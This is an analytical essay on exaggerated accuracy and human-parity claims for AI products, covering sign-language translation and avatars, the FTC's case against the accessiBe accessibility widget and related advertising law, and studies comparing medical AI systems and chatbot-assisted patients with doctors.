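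A demonstration of this kind can mislead even if every word in it is true. The makers choose the phrases, so a device that recognizes just 11 signs can appear fluent if they stick to those. The signer has usually practised with the device and knows how fast to go and where to hold her hands. A viewer who doesn't sign can tell whether the English is fluent and arrives quickly, but not whether it is correct.

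Retakes help too. Suppose a system translates 60% of sentences correctly, with mistakes falling at random. The chance of five correct sentences in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the makers film 30 takes, the chance of getting at least one perfect clip is

1 − (1 − 0.6⁵)³⁰ ≈ 0.91

The clip would be genuine, but a customer who tried five of her own sentences would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

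Enthusiastic customers can produce the same effect without meaning to. In September 2026, *Pixel 11's sign language translation feature looks seriously useful in real-world demo* (Keverenge, 2026) reported on a new Google feature that turns ASL into text. The evidence was a Reddit video in which the phone keeps up with a person signing. This is better evidence than a launch video because Google did not stage it. But people tend to share the clips that impressed them, and a viewer would have to know ASL to judge the translation.

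### The warning about avatars

Avatars translate in the other direction, from speech or text into signing, and the people who buy them often can't sign. A railway manager, for example, can see that an avatar moves smoothly but can't tell whether it signed the right platform number.

In March 2018 the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters issued a joint statement cautioning against using avatars to replace human signers (WFD and WASLI, 2018). They were concerned about how public authorities were deciding where to use avatars. They were most worried about information that is live, complex or important to deaf people's lives, such as news, emergency announcements and political statements. An interpreter prepares, thinks about the audience and adapts the message to it, and the two organizations saw no way for an avatar to do this.

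The two organisations praised the improvement in how avatars looked. They accepted avatars for fixed, pre-recorded information, such as where to check in at a hotel or queue at a station, provided that deaf people had advised on the signed sentences and the situation did not call for live signing or interaction.

Matt Huenerfauth's group at the Rochester Institute of Technology, which was developing ASL animations, speculated that exaggerated news and social media reports partly explained the timing of the WFD and WASLI statement (Kafle, Glasser and colleagues, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Fairness in the Context of Accessibility Research on Intelligent Systems*). These reports had presented preliminary university and company projects as almost magically accurate "translation" systems that would soon replace interpreters. The explanation is plausible, but the statement did not mention news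 reports, and the group offered no evidence from the people who wrote it.

Kafle and colleagues concluded that researchers have a duty not to overclaim in papers or press releases. They had devoted a page of their 2018 paper to this warning. Their system was meant for websites without signing. A person, probably a deaf signer, would write the script and correct the animation.

Several major Chinese channels used live signing avatars at the Beijing Winter Olympics in 2022, after a government call for more accessible television and amid a shortage of interpreters. Zheng and her team transcribed the avatars' signing, translated it back into Chinese and compared it with the original commentary. They found that a significant amount of key information was missing or distorted, though her article gives no figures. Deaf viewers generally couldn't understand the avatars. In the team's tests of leading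 Chinese products, avatars did well when the order of a sentence was similar in Chinese and sign language, but did poorly on sentences as simple as "fish are swimming in water", where a signer would show the fish and the water together.

According to Zheng, hearing viewers liked the avatars better than deaf viewers did. She is also the original source of a more serious accusation, that some companies in China promoted their avatars with real human signers and then released an immature AI version. She makes it in one sentence, without naming a company or describing a particular advertisement, so nobody can check it from what she wrote. She has inside experience from advising a major technology company on an avatar, but she doesn't say that company was among those she accuses. Her accusation resembles the one against iFlytek, where interpreters supplied a translation that the audience credited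 to a machine, but it rests on less evidence.

### Signing to a phone in 2026

Sign language technology has improved much since the gloves. Older camera systems turned signing into glosses, written labels for individual signs, and then into a sentence. People had to write the glosses for the training videos, which was slow and expensive. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (2026), a survey, describes newer methods that use large language models to make the output more fluent, or train one model on many sign languages.

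In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) introduced SL2T, a sign-language-to-text model, and called it "a breakthrough in quality and generality". SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts SL2T, an AI model that's designed to understand sign language* (2026) reports that Google trained it on more than 100,000 hours of data in over 50 sign languages, about a quarter of it in ASL. The phone tracks points on the signer's face, hands, arms and torso and sends their positions, but not the video, to Google's servers. For now the product translates only ASL into English. It launched on the Pixel 11, and *Google expands Gboard’s sign language interpreter* (Schenck, 2026) reports that select Samsung, Motorola and other Pixel phones began to receive it in December.

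Google has a strong case for the product. Hearing people have been able to dictate to their phones for years, while signers have had to type, often in a second language. Yuan (2026), a product manager at Google, describes a feature that reads facial expressions and body movements as well as hand shapes, and works with one-handed signing, which matters to someone holding a phone. Many users also read English well enough to check the message before sending it, whereas a deaf patient watching an avatar can't tell whether it has left something out.

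Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* reports a BLEURT score of 70 on FLEURS-ASL, a benchmark the model was not specifically trained for. BLEURT is a program's estimate of how well a translation matches the meaning of a reference translation, so a score of 70 does not mean that 70% of sentences are right. Many other papers use BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and phrases. *SLU-2K* (2026), a benchmark that scores translations by asking questions about their content, warns that a fluent translation can still lose a crucial fact.

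A user would learn more from Google's list of weaknesses. DataNorth's *Google DeepMind releases SL2T* describes an impact report that Google wrote with an advisory committee of Deaf organisations and experts. The model sometimes makes mistakes with rare signs, passive constructions and rapid fingerspelling, which is how signers spell out names. It also has trouble with classifier depictions, in which a handshape stands for a person or vehicle and its movement shows what happened. A signer might use one to tell the police how two cars collided. Glenn (2026) put the most important restriction in his headline, *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool 'Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication'*, whereas few of the parity announcements gave their limits such prominence.

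Companies that sell avatars are less cautious. Signapse, the British company behind *AI Sign Language Translator*, sells avatars that sign in British Sign Language and ASL for transport, websites and broadcasting. Station announcements are close to what WFD and WASLI accepted in 2018, provided deaf people have checked the sentences. But Signapse also advertises "real-time" signing for streams and events, which is the kind of use the two organisations warned about. In *Artificial Intelligence Driven Sign Language Interpreting Avatars*, a talk at a United Nations technology conference, Oncins (2026) said that captions and audio description had progressed, but that sign language interpreting "remains a major challenge".

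Avatars could help most where deaf people currently get only text. 3BL Media's *When Words Stay Silent*, an article promoting the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim's work on signed medicine leaflets, points out that written leaflets are a barrier for many deaf people. Leaflets are important enough that WFD and WASLI would worry about using avatars for them, but the content is fixed in advance, so a qualified deaf translator could check every signed sentence before a patient sees it.

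Better accuracy would not answer all the criticism. *Nothing about us without us* (2025), a survey of deaf and hard of hearing people in many countries, found that participants saw potential for more access and independence but worried about inaccurate translation, the loss of deaf culture and research run mainly by hearing people. The British Deaf Association (2025) complained that others had identified signers as beneficiaries of AI "with little effective engagement". Zheng had a similar experience. The company she advised welcomed her technical knowledge but did not fully act on her warning that the avatar would disappoint its users.

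Some critics want to change what sign language systems aim for, as well as who is involved in developing them. In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) object to comparing these systems with hearing interpreters, and would start instead from how deaf people sign with one another. Human parity would then be harder to define, because an interpreter's version would no longer automatically count as correct. In *Deaf in AI*, De Meulder (2025) also questions treating interpreters as the main form of access, and warns that AI tools can deepen existing inequalities. A deaf person might rather have a doctor who signs than any interpreter, human or artificial, and no translation benchmark measures that preference.

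## Automatic website accessibility: the accessiBe case and the law on AI advertising

An accessibility widget is software that a business adds to its website so that disabled visitors can use the site. Most buyers of these widgets, like most buyers of signing avatars, will never need the product themselves. One of the best-known widgets is accessWidget, made by accessiBe, a company founded in Israel in 2018. The company advertised that its AI could bring any website up to the international accessibility standard within 48 hours. In 2025 accessiBe paid $1 million to settle a case over that claim with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising.

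### What a widget does to a page

A blind person's screen reader works from a page's code, not its appearance. If the code for a search button contains only a picture of a magnifying glass, the screen reader may announce only "button". The site's owner can fix this by adding the word "search" to the code.

An owner who uses a widget pastes in one line of code instead, and that line fetches the widget company's software whenever someone opens the page. Perkins Access, the consultancy of a Massachusetts school for the blind, describes two kinds of widget. One adds a menu that lets visitors enlarge the text or change the colours. The other looks for faults, such as a picture without a description, and fills in what is missing as the page loads. accessWidget does both. The American Foundation for the Blind points out that widgets don't change the site's own code, so the faults come back if the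 owner stops paying.

The standard for website accessibility is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Version 2.1 has 78 testable requirements at three levels, A, AA and AAA (the FTC's complaint gives the total as 72). Regulators usually ask for level AA, which means meeting all 50 requirements at levels A and AA wherever they apply.

Software can test some of these without help. For contrast between text and background, it calculates

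contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Text of ordinary size needs a contrast of at least 4.5. A grey with a brightness of 0.181 scores 4.54 on a white page and passes, while the next lighter shade scores 4.48 and fails. A widget can simply darken the text.

Other requirements are only partly like this. In *Automated accessibility testing*, a guide for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Geiger considers software reliable where a rule has a clear pass or fail and does not depend on the content's meaning.

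| Part of the page | Software can check | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Whether it has a description | Whether the description is useful |
| Headings | Whether their levels are in order | Whether they describe what follows |
| Booking form | Whether its fields have labels | Whether someone can finish a booking without a mouse |
| Error message | Whether a screen reader will announce it | Whether it explains how to fix the error |

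The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes WCAG, states in *Selecting Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools* that these tools "can not determine accessibility, they can only assist in doing so".

Automatic repair would still be useful. The web designer Matthias Ott reports that in 2026, 95.9% of the million most popular home pages had at least one fault that software could detect, up from 94.8% a year earlier. Six simple types of fault, including faint text and missing labels, made up 96% of those found. A widget that fixed only those six types, and was advertised as doing only that, could help a lot of people.

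### One photograph on three pages

WebAIM's *Alternative Text*, a guide from an accessibility group at Utah State University, shows why picture descriptions are hard to automate. Its example is a photograph of Ellen Ochoa, the first Hispanic woman to go to space.

On the first page, the photograph appears beside a sentence about Ochoa's career. WebAIM recommends the description "Astronaut Ellen Ochoa", because sighted visitors can tell from her clothes that she is an astronaut. On the second page, a caption already gives her name and profession. The description should be empty so that the screen reader skips the picture instead of repeating the caption. On the third page, the photograph has the same caption but also links to an article about her, and the caption is not part of the link. The description should again be "Astronaut Ellen Ochoa", because an empty one would leave a blind visitor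 with a link that has no name.

A program that only checks whether a description exists would accept any text on all three pages, including a file name. An image-captioning model that looks only at the photograph would write the same sentence for all three. Under the standard, one bad description is enough for a page to fail. If software got 95% of descriptions right, with mistakes occurring at random, a page with 40 pictures would have about a 13% chance of having none (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13).

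Newer language models can read the text around a picture, which removes part of the problem. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, Kimi K2.5, on faulty pages. The model improved 80.2% of them and cut the average number of faults from 3.98 to 1.7. But it removed every fault from fewer than 26%, and about 30% of its repairs changed the structure of the page. Letting it revise its work in several rounds raised the cost by 52% without improving the results. A rule-checking program counted the faults, so even a page with none remaining could have had a misleading description. Other models may do better, but this one fell far short of being able to make any website compliant.

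### The FTC's case

The FTC's *Complaint*, announced in January 2025, describes advertisements going back to 2019 in which accessiBe promised that accessWidget's menu would meet about 30% of the WCAG requirements at once and its AI would handle the other 70% within 48 hours. The AI would then rescan the site every 24 hours and fix any new problems. The service cost $490 a year for a site with fewer than 1,000 pages.

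People who tested sites that used the widget found many failures. On a restaurant's site, a screen reader announced pictures of filet mignon and bison as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". Screen readers also read a 20% down payment in a mortgage calculator as "text" and a five-star rating as a "previous" button. People who use a keyboard instead of a mouse got stuck in a reservation form and could not move to another month. A site owner would miss a fault like the bread description, because a check for missing descriptions would have found nothing wrong.

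The FTC alleged such failures "in a number of instances" but gave no overall failure rate. It hardly needed one, because accessiBe's claim covered "any website". The company's own testers had also found errors on nearly all the sites they examined, so it is difficult to argue that accessiBe had good grounds for the claim.

accessiBe had limits in its small print too. Unless the customer bought further services, the widget did not repair PDF files, audio or video, and it did nothing for outside sites that handled a shop's payments or bookings. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the case but took no position on whether a business must make those outside sites accessible. He thought the failures on customers' own sites were enough.

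Buyers looking for independent reviews of accessiBe may have found reviews the company had paid for. AccessiBe gave the website Webdesigner Depot $1,900 for "accessiBe Review 2020" and approved the text before publication. The site added a small note about the partnership at the end of the review only after readers complained. According to the FTC, accessiBe also hired a marketing company to produce similar reviews and push criticism further down Google's results.

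The FTC made the settlement final on 21 April 2025. Its *Decision and Order* lasts for 20 years and requires accessiBe to pay $1 million. accessiBe may claim that its product makes any website compliant, or keeps it compliant, only if it already has evidence that professionals in the field would accept. It must also keep any test that contradicts its advertising. Each violation can cost up to $51,744. The $1 million payment equals about 2,000 standard subscriptions for one year, a modest sum for a company that says it has tens of thousands of satisfied customers and partners.

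accessiBe admitted nothing. accessiBe's *FTC Settlement Statement* calls the allegations largely the product of outdated information and flawed testing, and says that a third-party expert agreed. The settlement ended the case before any court could weigh that. The company also stresses that the FTC did not challenge its ability to make sites comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). That is true, but the FTC did not endorse that ability either. The ADA has no detailed technical standard for private companies' websites, so there is no list of requirements against which to test such a claim.

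accessiBe's message to its partners, *Our response to the FTC settlement*, is harder to defend. The company says the allegations focused on the disclosure of endorsements and on "caveats regarding WCAG conformance claims", but the first count in the complaint was that the central claim about the product was false, misleading or unsupported.

### Blind visitors

Makati, Tigwell and Shinohara studied blind and low-vision people's experiences with widgets in general, which researchers call overlays. Shinohara summarised the results in *Alumni Spotlight* (2024), on the site of CREATE, an accessibility research centre at the University of Washington. Of the 34 people who rated how well overlays make sites accessible, 16 chose "not at all effective", eight "not very", seven "somewhat" and three "very". Of those surveyed, 42% had stopped using sites with overlays, most often because the site had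 become less accessible.

One cause was the "screen reader mode" in some overlays, which interfered with the screen reader the visitor was already running. A shopper can go elsewhere when this happens, but some participants found overlays on sites they had to use, such as utility companies' sites. Other participants benefited from larger text or stronger contrast.

The survey is small, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer it, so it cannot show how often overlays make a site worse. But it does show that they sometimes do, which a business owner who assumes a widget can do no harm would not expect.

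*From Struggle to Success* (2026) presents AskEase, an assistant that guides screen reader users through software step by step without changing the original interface. Users decide whether to turn it on, whereas visitors to a site with a widget get whatever the owner has installed.

### Whom the FTC treated as deceived

The consumers in the accessiBe case were the businesses that bought the widget. In the FTC's press release, the head of its consumer protection bureau said that companies looking for help with WCAG must be able to trust what they are sold. The order requires accessiBe to give the FTC customer details so that it can refund "purchasers or subscribers". A blind man who could not book a table on a restaurant's site gets none of the $1 million, and the order does not require the restaurant to repair the site.

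The National Federation of the Blind supported the order and described the harm that deceptive advertising of accessibility products does to blind people. UsableNet, which also sells accessibility services, suggested that the settlement should reflect the wider harm to disabled people. The FTC thanked both and left the order unchanged. It told UsableNet that the order gave "comprehensive relief overall" and would have wide-ranging benefits.

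Disabled visitors may well benefit indirectly, because more owners may pay for proper repairs if accessiBe stops promising full compliance. A blind visitor can also sue under the ADA, but the defendant would be the restaurant or other business that believed the advertisement. Under the federal act, a private plaintiff can win changes to the site and legal costs, but not damages.

The FTC could also have accused accessiBe of an unfair practice, meaning one that causes consumers substantial injury which they cannot reasonably avoid and which no benefit outweighs. In 2023 it brought an unfairness case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. The shoppers had bought nothing from the system's developers and had seen no advertisement for it. Against accessiBe, the FTC would have had to show that the widget itself harmed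 visitors, since many of the sites were already inaccessible. People who left a site because it had got worse could have provided useful evidence of this harm.

### The US rules on deception and evidence

American advertising law has no special definition of an AI claim. Under the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, an advertisement is deceptive if a statement, omission or practice in it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

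Under a separate rule, called substantiation, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a company that guesses and turns out to be right has still broken the rule. An advertiser that says "tests prove" must have the tests. In other cases, the amount of evidence needed depends on the kind of product and claim, what experts would consider reasonable, the cost of getting the evidence, the benefit if the claim is true and the harm if it is false. The potential harm matters most for the people Morris had in mind. By this reasoning, a company that tells blind customers its app can read medicine labels needs much better evidence than one that says its app can name dog breeds.

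When an advertisement is aimed at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. Its standard examples are children, elderly people and the terminally ill, who may be especially ready to believe in a cure. The rule can make the test easier to pass, for instance when a drug company advertises to doctors, who know more about drugs than the public does.

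The rule would be valuable for an app sold directly to blind people. It did little for the blind visitors in the accessiBe case because accessiBe advertised to website owners. The rule depends on the audience for the advertisement, which may not include the people harmed by a false claim.

The order applies the same idea to the warnings it requires, which must be hard to miss, stay visible for long enough and, in software, be unavoidable. When the audience is a specific group, reasonable members of that group must be able to notice and understand them. The order does not bind OpenAI, but the safety message in ChatGPT's live video mode would have failed almost all of these requirements, because it vanished quickly and screen readers could not read it.

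### Claims that came down to a number

The accessiBe case was one of a series. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit lists five FTC settlements over AI-related practices in September 2024 and another that December with IntelliVision, a developer of facial recognition software. In 2025 the FTC settled with Workado, which sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. Texas brought a similar case in September 2024 against Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarises patients' records for hospital staff.

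| Company | What it advertised | What the regulator alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Workado | 98% accuracy in detecting AI-written text | 53% on general text in independent tests |
| IntelliVision | Face recognition free of racial and gender bias, trained on millions of faces | Not enough evidence for the claim about bias; photographs of only about 100,000 people |
| Pieces | Fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate |

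Workado's problem resembles the one with Microsoft's benchmarks. According to the FTC, Workado's model was trained mainly on academic writing, but the company advertised the tool for many other kinds of text. On a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, 53% accuracy is barely better than chance. If the tool wrongly flagged a student's essay, the student would have had more reason to complain than the teacher who bought it.

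The claim by Pieces would have been extremely hard to prove. If severe errors really occur once in 100,000 summaries, a hospital could check thousands and find none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below a value p, after checking n summaries without finding an error, one needs

n ≈ 3 / p

which for 1 in 100,000 comes to about 300,000 error-free summaries, each compared with the patient's record by someone able to recognise a severe error. Someone would also have to define "severe".

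The Texas settlement addressed this. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. But if it advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated or have an independent auditor assess its products. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses. Of all these cases, this settlement comes closest to what Morris admired in the rules for medicines, but the explanation goes to the hospital, and patients may never learn that an AI summarised their records.

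One of the September 2024 cases concerned a human parity claim. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company never tested whether the service's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such comparisons without evidence.

### Was Morris right that nobody regulated these promises?

In 2015 the FTC acted against the sellers of two phone apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, that claimed to assess the risk of skin cancer from a photograph. In 2016 it settled with the maker of Instant Blood Pressure, an app advertised as being as accurate as an ordinary cuff. This was a parity claim about health, and the FTC dealt with it under a law much older than smartphones. So Morris put it too strongly when she wrote in 2019 that she knew of no rules, comparable to those for medicines, on what companies may promise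 about apps and algorithms.

The rules on AI advertising are weaker than those for medicines. A drug company needs approval before it can sell a drug, while the FTC usually acts after people have bought the product. accessiBe had been making its claims since 2019, and the FTC's final order came in 2025. Some medical software needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, but an app that captions a conversation or describes a street normally does not.

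The FTC's direction in 2026 is less clear. Its commissioners approved the accessiBe complaint 5 to 0 under President Biden and the final order 3 to 0 under President Trump, so this kind of case has had support from both parties. In December 2025, however, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, another of the companies from September 2024, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. That case was about a tool that could write fake reviews, not about an exaggerated ability. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems". *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), written for a digital rights group, argues that a government should not decide what is true and that the FTC should return to protecting consumers.

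Some American states have passed laws about chatbots and health. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI developers from using titles or wording that suggest a chatbot's advice comes from a licensed health professional. Nevada bans companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, and Illinois bars them from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. California's law would stop a chatbot from calling itself a doctor, but a company could still advertise that the chatbot outscored doctors on an exam, provided the claim was accurate and did not mislead.

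European Union law is better suited to that kind of claim. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an advertisement can be misleading even if every fact in it is correct, and a court can require the company to produce its evidence. The directive also protects people who are particularly vulnerable because of illness, disability, age or credulity, if the company could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them. Unlike the American rule, it does not require the company to have aimed the advertisement at them.

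In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has applied to misleading advertising since April 2025. Under the Act, people may be vulnerable because of their circumstances, which would fit a traveller who falls ill and suddenly depends on a translation app. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. Britain's advertising code also requires companies to hold written evidence for objective claims before publishing them.

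These laws would do little about Morris's own example, a news article that reports human parity in translation, because it is not illegal for a journalist to misunderstand a benchmark, and a research paper is not usually an advertisement. The EU's consumer directive would not have covered accessiBe's customers either, because they bought the widget as businesses, though a weaker directive on misleading advertising protects traders. The European Accessibility Act protects blind customers in the EU more directly. Since June 2025, it has required banks and most online shops to make their services accessible, even if the owner believed that a widget had already done so.

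## Medical AI: beating doctors on a test and helping patients

Some of the boldest human parity claims concern medicine. In June 2018, the London company Babylon Health announced that its AI could give health advice "on-par with practicing clinicians" (London Loves Business, *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors in global healthcare first*, 2018). The AI, a chatbot, asked people about their symptoms and suggested what might be wrong.

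Babylon had tested its chatbot on questions for the final exam that British family doctors (GPs) must pass. It scored 81%, which the company compared with a figure of 72% for doctors. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, called the claim "dubious" because the questions came from revision material and might not match the range or standard of the real exam. Reports differ on what the 72% was. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, described it as the average mark, but Postelnicu, in *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam*, described it as the average pass mark, which a typical successful candidate would have exceeded. MobiHealthNews reported that on a separate test of 100 questions that Babylon devised, the chatbot scored 80% and seven doctors scored between 64% and 94%.

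The college, in turn, overstated the limits of AI. Its vice chair said in ITPro's *Doctors reject AI chatbot that is 'more accurate than a GP'* that "no app or algorithm will be able to do what a GP does", which is a prediction about all future software. Researchers writing in *The Lancet* more usefully pointed out that doctors had typed the symptoms into the chatbot in Babylon's own study, although the company had built it for the public.

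Babylon went public in New York in 2021 at a valuation of about $4 billion, made heavy losses and collapsed in 2023. It failed for financial reasons, so its collapse does not show how well the chatbot worked.

### Microsoft's system and its 21 doctors

Microsoft gave its own diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, a much harder test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The journal picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to one diagnosis.

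A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI requests. If they order a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Doctors reviewed 508 of its answers and flagged eight as potentially problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis. Another language model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the right diagnosis.

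MAI-DxO makes a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of the most likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one tracks the cost and one checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model on its own focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, also running on o3, first asked about hand sanitiser, then confirmed with a blood test that the patient had drunk it, at a cost of $795.

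The most accurate version of MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. Twenty-one doctors, who tried only the newest 56 cases, averaged 19.9%. King and Nori (2025) described this in Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, as "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". *Fortune*'s headline shortened the comparison to "four times more accurately than doctors", though Mikhail (2025), in *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, attributed the claim to Microsoft.

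The doctors had a median of 12 years in practice, but 17 of them worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists, and they were solving cases that would normally go to specialists. They worked alone, through a text chat, and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information.

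Microsoft had good reason to bar the doctors from searching online, because the cases are on the internet and a search for the symptoms could have turned up the published answer. But a GP with a baffling patient would look things up and ask a colleague. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that the study had taken away the resources that define modern medical practice, and that 21 doctors were too few to support broad conclusions. The sample is too small to generalise about doctors, but its size does little to explain the gap between these doctors and the AI, since even the best of the 21 scored only 41%.

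The announcement also said that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis more cost-effectively than doctors. A reader could easily assume that the version with the 85.5% score was the cheaper option, but its tests cost $7,184 per case, against $2,963 for the doctors. A thriftier version scored 79.9% and spent $2,396. "Cost-effectively" is still a defensible word if one divides the cost by the share of correct diagnoses:

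MAI-DxO: $7,184 / 0.855 ≈ $8,400 per correct diagnosis

Doctors: $2,963 / 0.199 ≈ $14,900 per correct diagnosis

### The fairer comparison in 2026

Microsoft published a new study in *Science* in October 2026. This time it also tested doctors who could use textbooks and the internet, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026). The study added a second set of more typical cases from a large database of emergency room admissions. The 2026 scores in the table below come from *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026).

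| Study and cases | Doctors' resources | MAI-DxO | Doctors | AI score divided by doctors' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, very hard cases | None | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 |
| 2026, very hard cases | None | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
| 2026, very hard cases | Textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| 2026, more typical emergency cases | Not stated | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

With reference materials, the doctors scored 14 points higher on the hard cases. The critics were therefore right that the 2025 baseline was too low, and "four times" became "more than twice" mainly because Microsoft had let the doctors use references. The AI still solved 47 more of every 100 hard cases than doctors with references did, and 33 more of every 100 emergency cases. On these tests, it is much better at diagnosis than a generalist working alone.

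Neither study included specialists or teams. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether such a system should be compared with an individual doctor or a whole hospital. Microsoft's baseline is useful to someone whose only doctor is a distant GP, but less so to a patient in a teaching hospital, where a dozen specialists may discuss her case. Microsoft called its 2025 announcement *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* and the next one *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and neither title distinguishes between these patients.

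### What a simulated case leaves out

None of the patients in the journal's cases was healthy or had a minor condition. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal when the public asks about ordinary aches. Suppose 1,000 people consult an app about a headache and five of them have a dangerous condition. If the app catches 85% of the dangerous cases and wrongly alarms 10% of everybody else, it will send about four people to hospital who need to go and about 100 who don't. The false-alarm rate in this example is invented, and scores on the journal's hard cases can't provide the real one. The emergency cases in the 2026 study are more ordinary, though people admitted to hospital are also mostly ill.

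The Gatekeeper also gives better answers than most patients would. It has access to the whole case file, interprets every question correctly and replies in clinical language. In the hand sanitiser case, it confirmed the exposure in response to MAI-DxO's first question about it. A real patient might deny it or be too confused to remember.

Another study, published in spring 2026, used the records of real emergency patients. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). This is stronger evidence than a teaching case, because the records were as incomplete as emergency records usually are. But the model worked only from text that hospital staff had written and could not see or hear the patient. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than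 doctors* (2026), David Reich, the chief clinical officer of a New York hospital group, who was not involved in the study, said the AI was "possibly ready for prime time". For him, the open question was "how the heck do you introduce it into clinical workflows" in a way that improves care.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently. The company has not given a start date.

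### People with a chatbot at home

Patients do not have to wait for Microsoft to release MAI-DxO. In the 2025 study, o3 scored 78.6% on the hard cases with only a short set of instructions, and at the time anyone could use it by subscribing to ChatGPT. That score does not show that a person with a chatbot can diagnose herself about as well as the chatbot can.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested that assumption with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing someone with a medical problem at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the problem and choose one of five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively, and the control group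 used whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The chatbot users did no better than the control group on either task. They did worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of getting one right were about 1.8 times as high.

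The 56.3% that the models scored on their own deserves as much attention as the fall from 94.9%. A patient with chest pain needs to know whether to call an ambulance more urgently than she needs the name of the disease, and the models were much weaker at judging that, even when given every detail. Someone who had read only that chatbots get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams would probably not expect this weakness.

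### Where the information went

The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information (Nature Asia, 2026). One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, reported severe stomach pains after a takeaway but didn't say how often the pain came or where it was, which a doctor would have asked. The chatbot suggested indigestion, and so did the participant.

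More was lost on the way back. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, yet fewer than 34.5% of the users' final answers included one. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, no more than about half of the users who had seen a relevant condition on the screen can have written it down:

0.345 / 0.657 ≈ 0.53

This is probably because the chatbots typically offered several possibilities, some right and some wrong, and users had to choose between them. A doctor could rule out the unlikely ones, but the participants had turned to the chatbot because they couldn't do this themselves.

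The models were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither user could have known that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice, and few people with a splitting headache will describe it twice to see whether the answer changes.

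Bean and colleagues then replaced the human participants with simulated patients, played by a language model that had read the scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Tests that use software in place of patients, including Microsoft's, may therefore overstate how well a system would help real people. The simulated patients used the same chatbots as the human participants, which suggests that much of the loss is avoidable.

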